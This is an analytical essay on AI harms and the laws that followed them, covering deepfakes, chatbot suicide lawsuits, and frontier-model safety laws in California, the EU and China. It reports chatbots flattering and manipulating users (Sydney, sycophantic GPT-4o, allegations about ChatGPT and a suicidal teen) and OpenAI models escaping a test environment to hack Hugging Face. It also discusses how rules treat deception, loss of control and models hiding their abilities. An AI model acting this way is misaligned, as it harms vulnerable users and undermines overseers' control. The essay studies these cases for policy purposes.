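Congress has passed a law on sexual deepfakes but none specifically on election deepfakes, which fits the evidence about harm. Nearly every state has criminal rules on sexual deepfakes, while 28 have laws on election deepfakes. Policy departed from the evidence mainly in its timing. Deeptrace published its 96% figure in 2019, but federal law did not require platforms to remove the images until 2026. By contrast, the FCC responded to a single robocall within two weeks.

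Election deepfakes got attention before sexual deepfakes, even though sexual deepfakes had thousands of identifiable victims. Many of those victims avoid publicity, and few had an organisation behind them, whereas politicians could easily picture themselves as the victims of an election deepfake. The FCC could also apply an existing law to election deepfakes, while Congress had to write a new one for sexual deepfakes.

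The Take It Down Act targets the most common kind of deepfake harm, and large platforms can reasonably be expected to meet its deadline. Its main weakness is that it applies only after publication and depends on victims finding the images. The EU ban addresses the cause more directly because it applies to the tools, though it came eleven months after the Grok scandal and long after undressing apps had become popular. The ban may also be easier to adjust, since the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 and can revise them later. Congress will find it harder to correct the Take It Down Act without figures on how many images platforms remove and how many they remove by mistake.

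## Chatbot failures: from public embarrassments to deaths

Sexual deepfakes mostly harm people who never used the tool that made them, whereas chatbots can also harm their users. The first chatbot failures to make headlines mainly embarrassed the companies responsible. Laws on chatbots came later, after parents said chatbots had contributed to their children's deaths.

### Tay, Sydney and Grok

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated how a young American talks. Users got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, partly by telling it to repeat their words, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. The company apologised and said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one.

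Seven years later Microsoft added a chatbot, known internally as Sydney, to its search engine Bing. In a two-hour conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, Sydney generated declarations of love and messages urging him to leave his wife. Microsoft had noticed that the chatbot was more likely to go wrong in sessions of 15 or more questions, so it limited users to five questions per session. Microsoft began to relax the limit within days.

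In July 2025 Grok posted praise of Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed faulty instructions that had been active for about 16 hours, including one not to be afraid of offending people. A Turkish court used existing law to block posts that insulted President Erdoğan. Less than a week after the scandal, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

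No government appears to have passed a binding rule because of any of these failures. That was reasonable for Tay, which Microsoft could switch off. Sydney deserved more attention, because it showed that a chatbot could behave well in short exchanges and badly in long, emotional ones. Like the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, it was a warning about a fault that other operators' systems might have. Microsoft published what it had learned, but nobody had to check other chatbots for the same weakness.

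### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Italy's data-protection authority acted before any legislature did. In February 2023 it ordered the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. At the end of March it issued a similar order against OpenAI. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages, and it cited a recent leak of users' data.

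OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding a clearer privacy notice, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and a question about the user's age. Italy's data-protection authority could act this quickly because European law already gave it the power to do so. But that law concerns how companies handle data, so the changes did little to affect what ChatGPT might tell a distressed teenager, and a child could get past the age question by lying.

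### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October. She alleges in her complaint that he spent months talking to chatbots that played fictional characters, became attached to one of them and told it about suicidal thoughts. She also alleges that the company designed its product to make children dependent on it. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to continue and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google settled several chatbot lawsuits in early 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. Garcia's was among them, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

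Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August. According to their complaint, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later discussed suicide with it for months. They allege that it gave him information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help with a suicide note. They also say that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the company never cut off a conversation or alerted anyone.

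OpenAI denies responsibility. In its reply to the court, it said that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its safeguards, and that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used it. But on the day his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, the same weakness Microsoft had seen in Sydney.

More families have sued since. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts four new private suits over personal harm in one week of October 2026, on top of a dozen earlier ones from the same legal group. A California court is handling many of them together. *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (KQED, 2026) reports that families were still waiting in December to learn whether the company could be held legally responsible.

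### The laws of 2025

New York passed the first American law on companion chatbots in May 2025, as part of its state budget. Since November 2025, the law has required operators to maintain a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human.

California's SB 243 followed in October. Its sponsors had introduced it in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued and before Adam Raine died. According to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*, Raine's death and leaked Meta documents about "romantic" and "sensual" chats with children brought the bill more attention.

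California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours to take a break. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

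From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. An earlier version of the bill, from July 2025, also required independent audits and data on how often suicidal thoughts came up in conversations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Without those data, the number of referrals could mislead. If 1,000 users of each of two chatbots expressed suicidal thoughts, and one operator referred 900 of them to a hotline while the other referred 300, the more negligent operator would report fewer referrals and could look safer.

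The federal government has mainly sought information from companies. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children. The orders don't change what the companies may sell. The FTC took almost four years to publish the results of a similar study of social media.

### How common the harm is, and how it arises

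In its first published estimates of these signs of distress, from October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

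These numbers measure how many people in distress use ChatGPT, not how many it harms. They are also sensitive to small errors. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged 0.1% of users, about two-thirds of those counted as suicidal would have been counted by mistake. The method could also miss people who express themselves indirectly, and OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect.

Deaths are hard to interpret too. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, a group of 800 million people would have about 72,000 suicides a year even if chatbots had no effect. Some of those people will have used a chatbot heavily by coincidence. If chatbots raised or lowered the rate by only 1%, they would cause or prevent about 720 deaths a year, and nobody could see the change in national statistics. In a survey by McBain and colleagues,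 about 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice, and more than 90% of those said it helped.

Evidence on how the harm arises is a little better. Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot but let people choose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The lawsuits describe a similar pattern, in which a vulnerable person talks to an agreeable chatbot for weeks or months and gradually withdraws from others.

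SB 243 addresses only part of this pattern. Setzer knew he was not talking to a real person, according to the New York Times, and Character.AI already displayed a notice that its characters' words were made up. A reminder after three hours would not reach someone who talks for an hour every night. The crisis protocol is more relevant, but if OpenAI's account of the Raine case is right, repeated referrals were not enough. SB 243 does not require anyone to test whether a chatbot keeps refusing to encourage suicide late in a long conversation, which matters more than reminders or referrals.

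### How a sycophantic model passed its tests

A chatbot is sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them when it shouldn't. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an exchange, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT celebrated the hunger.

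The fault came from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This and other changes had each looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

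OpenAI then put the model through its usual checks:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | Did not stop the release |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some thought it seemed "slightly off" |
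| Trial with a small group of users | Whether people liked it | They did |

None of the checks measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked and then tested whether users liked it. A more flattering model would do well on both, so the user trial rewarded sycophancy and could not serve as an independent check, however many people took part. Only the expert testers noticed a problem, and OpenAI overruled them because their doubts were subjective and the other results were good.

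By Sunday 27 April, users' reactions had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

OpenAI then added sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations and promised to hold back a model over behaviour problems even if the only evidence was indirect measures or testers' judgment. It also planned to let volunteers try models early and to announce even subtle updates. In August it reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5% for GPT-4o. But OpenAI wrote the test and trained the model, and single prompts don't show how a model behaves after weeks of conversation.

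Adam Raine died two weeks before the April update, so the update can't have contributed to his death. His parents' complaint concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o, which they also consider dangerously agreeable. No law required OpenAI to test for excessive agreeableness before the update or to make the changes it made afterwards.

### The laws of 2026

California's governor signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. The state Senate had passed it by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4 (California State Senate, *A Victory for Children*). OpenAI supported it (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). New York's governor signed a second chatbot law on 28 October. Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of its sponsors, had said it was needed to prevent deaths like Raine's (Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots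 For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* covers the debate).

Adam's Law (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) and New York's *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) regulate chatbot design much more closely than SB 243 does.

| | SB 243 | Adam's Law | New York's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | July 2027 for most duties | January 2027 |
| Long use | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | One hour per session and two hours a day by default | No time limit |
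| Memory of past chats | No rule | Off by default for minors | No use of minors' health or personal details from earlier sessions |
| Flattery | No rule | "Reasonable measures" to prevent excessive praise of minors | Banned for minors |
| Assessment before release | None | Risk assessment for new or substantially modified chatbots | None |
| Adults | Disclosure and crisis protocol | No new protection if the operator has checked their age; otherwise most of the design rules apply to all users | No new protection if the operator has checked their age |

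The two new laws are better targeted than SB 243 because they address flattery, long use and emotional dependence. Adam's Law also requires operators to look for problems before release, but it lets them choose the evaluations and sets no pass mark. Operators must reassess an existing chatbot only after a change that "materially" affects how it works or performs. OpenAI had expected its April 2025 update to be fairly subtle, so a company in the same position might conclude that this requirement did not apply.

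It is also unclear which chatbots the California laws cover. Both use SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. The California Legislature's *SB 243*, an analysis prepared for lawmakers, contrasted "general-use models such as ChatGPT" with products marketed as companions. ChatGPT can probably meet the definition, and it would be odd if Adam's Law did not cover it, since Adam used ChatGPT, but a court may have to decide. New York avoids the problem by covering almost any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation.

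That breadth makes New York's law more burdensome. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version would cover homework tutors and coding assistants. The final law exempts some tools, but only if they can't respond on other topics. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several banned categories are broad or undefined (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). With penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, a cautious company may stop serving minors.

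One of New York's prohibitions could make a chatbot less safe. Read literally, it stops a chatbot from using what a child disclosed about their mental health in an earlier session. If a child described suicidal thoughts on Monday and asked an ambiguous question on Tuesday, the chatbot would have to ignore Monday's disclosure when answering. California's restriction on memory exempts information needed to keep the child safe.

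The biggest omission in both new laws is adults, who get no extra protection once an operator has checked their age. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. OpenAI's estimates of suicidal planning and psychosis cover users of all ages, and nothing suggests that only children are vulnerable. Lawmakers have a reason to treat adults differently, since adults have a stronger claim to decide what they read and whom they talk to. But requiring tests of whether safeguards still work in long conversations would protect adults without restricting what they can discuss.

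The new laws came too late for Setzer and Raine, but they are still early given that children will probably use chatbots for decades. California's timetable is flawed because Adam's Law removes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, apparently from January 2027, but most of the replacements don't apply until July.

It will be hard to tell whether the laws need correcting. California operators must have an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that, but only a summary will be public (CalMatters, 2026). Legislators dropped a plan for the attorney general to report on the audits every year. New York's attorney general can ban more features by regulation, which will help if companies find new ways to simulate friendship, but apparently can't lift a ban that does more harm than good.

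Several states are also relying on laws they already had. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so in October. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, and the states cite sycophancy as evidence that it tried to build dependence. If the states win, liability could give chatbot companies a reason to find their own weaknesses, as it did for oil tanker companies. It would work less well for chatbots, because investigators can trace spilled oil to a ship more easily than a suicide to a chatbot.

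### Whether victims produce laws

Tay, Sydney and Grok's posts led to no statutes, while lawmakers in New York and California passed at least four chatbot laws after Garcia sued. This fits the idea that identifiable victims do more than strange behaviour to prompt legislation. Garcia campaigned for SB 243, and Raine's parents publicly supported the law named after their son.

Still, the comparison does not isolate the effect of having an identifiable victim. A death is far worse than an offensive post, so legislators may have been responding to the severity of the harm. Chatbots also had far more users in 2025 than in 2016. And the US Constitution makes it hard to ban even repellent opinions from a chatbot, whereas legislators have more room to protect children from a product.

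One identifiable victim is not always enough to bring about a law. In 2023 a Belgian man died by suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on the app Chai, and his widow told the newspaper La Libre that he would still be alive without it. The case received international coverage but does not seem to have led to a law on chatbots. He was an adult, and his widow stayed anonymous. The American cases involved children whose parents were willing to testify, and groups such as Common Sense Media, which helped develop New York's 2026 bill, had proposals ready.

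Victims seem to matter most when officials need a new law. Italy's data-protection authority restricted Replika and ChatGPT without waiting for a death, because it already had the power to act and did not need to persuade a legislature.

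## Laws built on testing and disclosure in California, the European Union and China

While some lawmakers were responding to the deaths of teenagers, others were writing rules for disasters that had not happened, such as an epidemic started with the help of AI. They therefore had to rely on tests, forecasts and what companies disclosed about their own models. California, the European Union and China have all adopted such rules, which differ in the dangers a developer has to look for and in what happens if it finds one.

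### SB 1047 and the veto

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener covering models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that later replaced it, summarizes SB 1047's main requirements. Before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the whole model down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor. *SB 1047* would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling such harm.

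The developer would have judged its own test results, without first needing a regulator's approval as drug makers need the FDA's. If it judged them badly, the state could have taken it to court. The fine for a first offence could have been up to 10% of the computing cost of training the model, or $10 million for a model at the cost threshold. For a repeat offence, it could have been up to 30%.

Pho (2026) recalls in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's members of Congress, including Representative Zoe Lofgren, took the unusual step of writing an open letter to Governor Gavin Newsom about the bill. They told him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He argued that covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security,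 because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even when the model wasn't used in a risky setting. He wrote that any law had to rest on "empirical evidence and science", but that California could not wait for a catastrophe.

Newsom's complaint about size does little to explain his veto of SB 1047, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The difference is that SB 1047 would have required developers to prevent unreasonable risks, while SB 53 mostly requires them to explain how they handle risk.

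### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked three experts, Jennifer Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li, to lead a study of how California should govern frontier models. Their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Because the science of AI evaluation is immature, the report counted simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as evidence alongside observed harm. It did not adopt the standard of evidence in the congressional letter.

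The report called its approach "trust but verify". Companies know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices. It also makes them publish enough for others to check, and protects those who check, including whistleblowers and outside evaluators. One of the report's examples of what can happen without disclosure was the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and cancer.

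Wiener rebuilt a smaller bill, SB 53, around these recommendations, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025). Newsom signed it that September. Every developer that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework".

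The framework must describe which abilities the company would treat as dangerous, how it tests for them and what safeguards it applies if it finds them. It must also cover the use of outside assessors, protection against theft of the model, and risks from models that the company uses internally. The company sends the state a confidential summary of those internal risks, normally every three months. But the law sets no standard for the tests or safeguards, so a company could comply by describing weak tests and carrying them out as described. The law does prohibit companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the published framework some legal weight.

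SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The single-incident requirement excludes harm that builds up one person at a time, like the harm alleged in the chatbot lawsuits.

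The definition of a critical safety incident is narrower than the name suggests.

| What happens | What else must be true |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them | Death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm results |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury results |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

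Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. If spies stole the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody had been hurt yet, the developer would not have to report the theft under this definition. The developer must report a qualifying incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

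Some of these gaps came from late bargaining. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators met opponents' concerns by limiting certain kinds of incident to those that result in harm, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic supported the bill, and OpenAI lobbied against it.

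### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), is the most detailed study of how California is implementing SB 53. It describes a year in which models exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases, turning some hypothetical risks into documented ones. The report still calls the law a critical first step, but finds that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. Basic choices also remain, such as how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

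The study is more useful as a guide for officials than as evidence of whether the law has reduced risk. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California report, so he was assessing a law built on his own recommendations. Outsiders also cannot easily check the results yet, because the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first summary of incidents until January 2027.

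In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Pho reports that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The closest reporting category covers deceptive models, but it requires a model to deceive its own developer and to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

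OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could break a third party's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This would close the gap that the hack revealed, but it is so closely fitted to that hack that it could miss a model that sabotaged its developer's own safety research. An executive cited in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) thinks the request could also protect OpenAI's lead, since smaller rivals would find the safeguards harder to afford. Even if that is true, the safeguards may still be necessary.

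Newsom went further in September, ordering state agencies to prepare new safety plans, which LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The resulting recommendations include state-set safety standards, compulsory independent testing, wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, Governor of California, 2026). They would also let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors. None of these recommendations is law yet. The state's attorney general has also sued OpenAI over the hack. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (Attorney General of California) cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

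Other states had already copied SB 53. New York's RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in 2025, was based on "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced this with California's definition. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan note in *The new frontier* that New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The amendment lowered the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe, but it also seems to have dropped some near misses that the original text covered, such as a model acting on its own in a way that showed an increased risk of critical harm. Illinois also has a law based on safety frameworks and incident reports, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's and New York's.

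### The European Union's duties for the largest models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Members of the European Parliament pushed for them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules, partly to protect their own AI companies. The final compromise put the heaviest duties on models with "systemic risk".

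The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold because of its test results, its number of users or other evidence. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models it has missed.

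That flexibility matters because compute thresholds go out of date. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given ability halves every eight months. After two years, a developer could match a model at California's threshold with one-eighth of the computing power (10²⁶ ÷ 2³ = 1.25 × 10²⁵), which is far below that threshold and just above the EU's. After about 27 months, an equally capable new model could fall below both thresholds, but the Commission could still designate it.

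Under the EU's AI Act, developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them fail, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. All of them must still follow the Act.

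The safety chapter names four risks that every signatory has to evaluate:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale or sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of many people, or of people making important decisions

For each risk, the company must decide in advance what level is acceptable. It must then test the model, estimate the risk with safeguards in place, and proceed only if that risk is acceptable. Testers must try hard to bring out the model's full abilities and guard against the model hiding them. The company must also use independent evaluators unless it can show that the model is similar to one already known to be safe or it cannot find anyone qualified. It reports the results to the EU's AI Office in a report on the model. SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to most of these steps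 but sets no standard for how well it must carry them out.

The code also goes further on incidents. Its reporting deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights elsewhere, so a hack like the one on Hugging Face might count even if nobody was hurt. It is less clear whether the Act applies to a model that its developer is still testing and has not yet put on the market.

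These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, restrict it or withdraw it from the market, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months is too short to judge how the Commission will use its powers, and its investigations of technology companies have often taken years. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with the AI Act up to June 2026, finds that governments are converging on the same broad outline but still disagree on definitions and scope.

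### China's assessments before release

China comes closest to premarket approval. Since August 2023, companies offering the public generative AI services that can influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. In practice, these companies need the regulator's acceptance before a full public launch. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

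A technical standard from early 2024 lists 31 risks that companies test for, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state or harm national unity. The rest include discrimination, breaches of privacy, theft of trade secrets, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A later national standard kept the same basic design.

Unlike SB 53, the Chinese standard has pass marks. The company samples at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

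These tests measure ordinary behaviour better than they rule out rare disasters. A model that answers one forbidden question in 20 can pass. If each new wording had the same independent 5% chance of getting an answer, a user who tried ten wordings would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). That may be tolerable for a rude or politically unwelcome answer but not for instructions to make a pathogen. The standard sets no pass mark for whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon or whether it would escape its operator's control. The assessment also applies only to public services, so a company can train a dangerous model and use it internally without going through it.

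China's system shows that a government can require tests before release on a large scale, but it is much weaker evidence that such tests reduce catastrophic risk, because they are mostly designed to detect other problems.

### How much evidence a government should wait for

Newsom's veto was part of a wider argument about "evidence-based AI policy". *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, argued that governments should meet a high standard of evidence about the risks before adopting policies that commit them heavily. It called for research on marginal risk and for a plan that matches policies to different circumstances. Bommasani was later a lead writer of the California report, which adds that policy should generate evidence through disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. The main worry behind this position is that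 a hasty rule could be useless and hard to remove, as the 1,500-hour rule for pilots proved to be.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high bar for evidence is harder to meet for some risks than for others, because researchers learn most about harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. Openly racist statements in a model's answers, for example, are easier to find than subtle differences in how it describes people from different groups. A good safety record can also mislead, since the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Companies also choose what to reveal. Microsoft shared some lessons from its Sydney chatbot, but Casper and colleagues complain that it never published a report on the technical and institutional choices that led to the chatbot's problems.

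Their other objection concerns motives. Tobacco and fossil-fuel interests spent years demanding more proof in order to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues describe the people who ask for evidence as a diverse group and do not accuse all of them of doing the same. But they point out that the 2024 article did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors, including Fei-Fei Li, had ties to for-profit companies. The article later included a note that some affiliations were missing, but the note did not list them. Readers should know about such ties, although an author's business interests cannot show whether the argument is right.

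The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Both want governments to make companies reveal more about their models, and Casper and colleagues list 15 policies that would help governments find and study risks. The crux is whether a government should impose costly limits before anyone has seen the harm. A simple cost-benefit rule helps here. A rule is worth having if:

(cut in the yearly chance of a disaster) × (cost of the disaster) > (yearly cost of the rule)

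If a disaster would cost $1 billion, the property threshold in SB 53, a disclosure rule costing $5 million a year would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of the disaster by half a percentage point. A restriction costing $500 million a year would have to lower it by 50 points, so it is reasonable to ask for more evidence before imposing the restriction, as Bommasani and colleagues do. But if the disaster would cost $100 billion, the restriction also needs to lower the chance by only half a point. Casper and colleagues have the better argument in that case, because demanding proof that a harm has already occurred would be a mistake. These calculations do not provide a way to estimate how much a rule would lower the chance.

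### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment sets out restrictions that take effect once a test finds a specified ability. It is meant to let people agree on rules even when they disagree about how soon that ability will arrive. Suppose one legislator thinks there is a 5% chance that within two years a model will be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, and another puts the chance at 80%. They probably won't agree on whether to impose expensive safeguards today. But they might agree on a law that imposes them once a test finds the ability, because the first expects the law to cost almost nothing and the second expects it to be ready in time.

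Companies already use such thresholds. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its forthcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work on the model until it could add stronger security, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. But OpenAI had set the threshold itself, and it announced the result only weeks after its models had hacked Hugging Face. A threshold is useful only if it is reached before the ability does damage. It therefore has to be set some way below the level at which a model becomes dangerous, and developers have to test models during training as well as before release.

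The other weakness is that the party running the test often wants a particular result. A developer that would have to delay a product if its model scored 80% has a reason not to try hard to get the model to score that high. SB 53 lets the developer decide both what triggers a commitment and what the developer must then do. The EU code also leaves many of the details to the developer, but it adds outside evaluators and a regulator that can reject the result.

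### Evidence, bargaining and incidents

Evidence shaped the general design of SB 53 more than its specific numbers. The California report supported incident reporting, whistleblower protection and disclosure, and the leading companies already had published frameworks, as the act's findings state. But the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations was taken from SB 1047, and no study shows that a model becomes dangerous at that point. Bargaining produced the revenue threshold, the small penalties, the lack of audits and the requirement of actual harm. A July 2025 version, described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down in an emergency. The final law omits this requirement, and sixteen months later the state proposed compulsory shutdown plans in response to incidents.

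The EU took up general-purpose models because a new product had become popular. Governments then bargained over how many rules there should be, and experts worked out the details in the code. China's test questions come more from its older controls on internet content than from research on what advanced models can do.

| | California | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and crimes, loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Political and other unlawful content, discrimination, privacy |
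| Who chooses the tests | Developer | Developer, within the code's requirements | Developer, within a state standard |
| Pass mark | None | Set by the developer, open to challenge | Set by the standard |
| Can officials keep a model off the market? | Not under SB 53 | Yes, since August 2026 | Yes, for public services |

The EU has the best-targeted rules of the three. Its code covers the catastrophic risks in California's SB 53, adds manipulation, and makes companies test both a model's abilities and its safeguards. SB 53's definition of an incident excludes most warnings of the dangers it covers. China's system addresses some common harms, but much of its testing serves political control.

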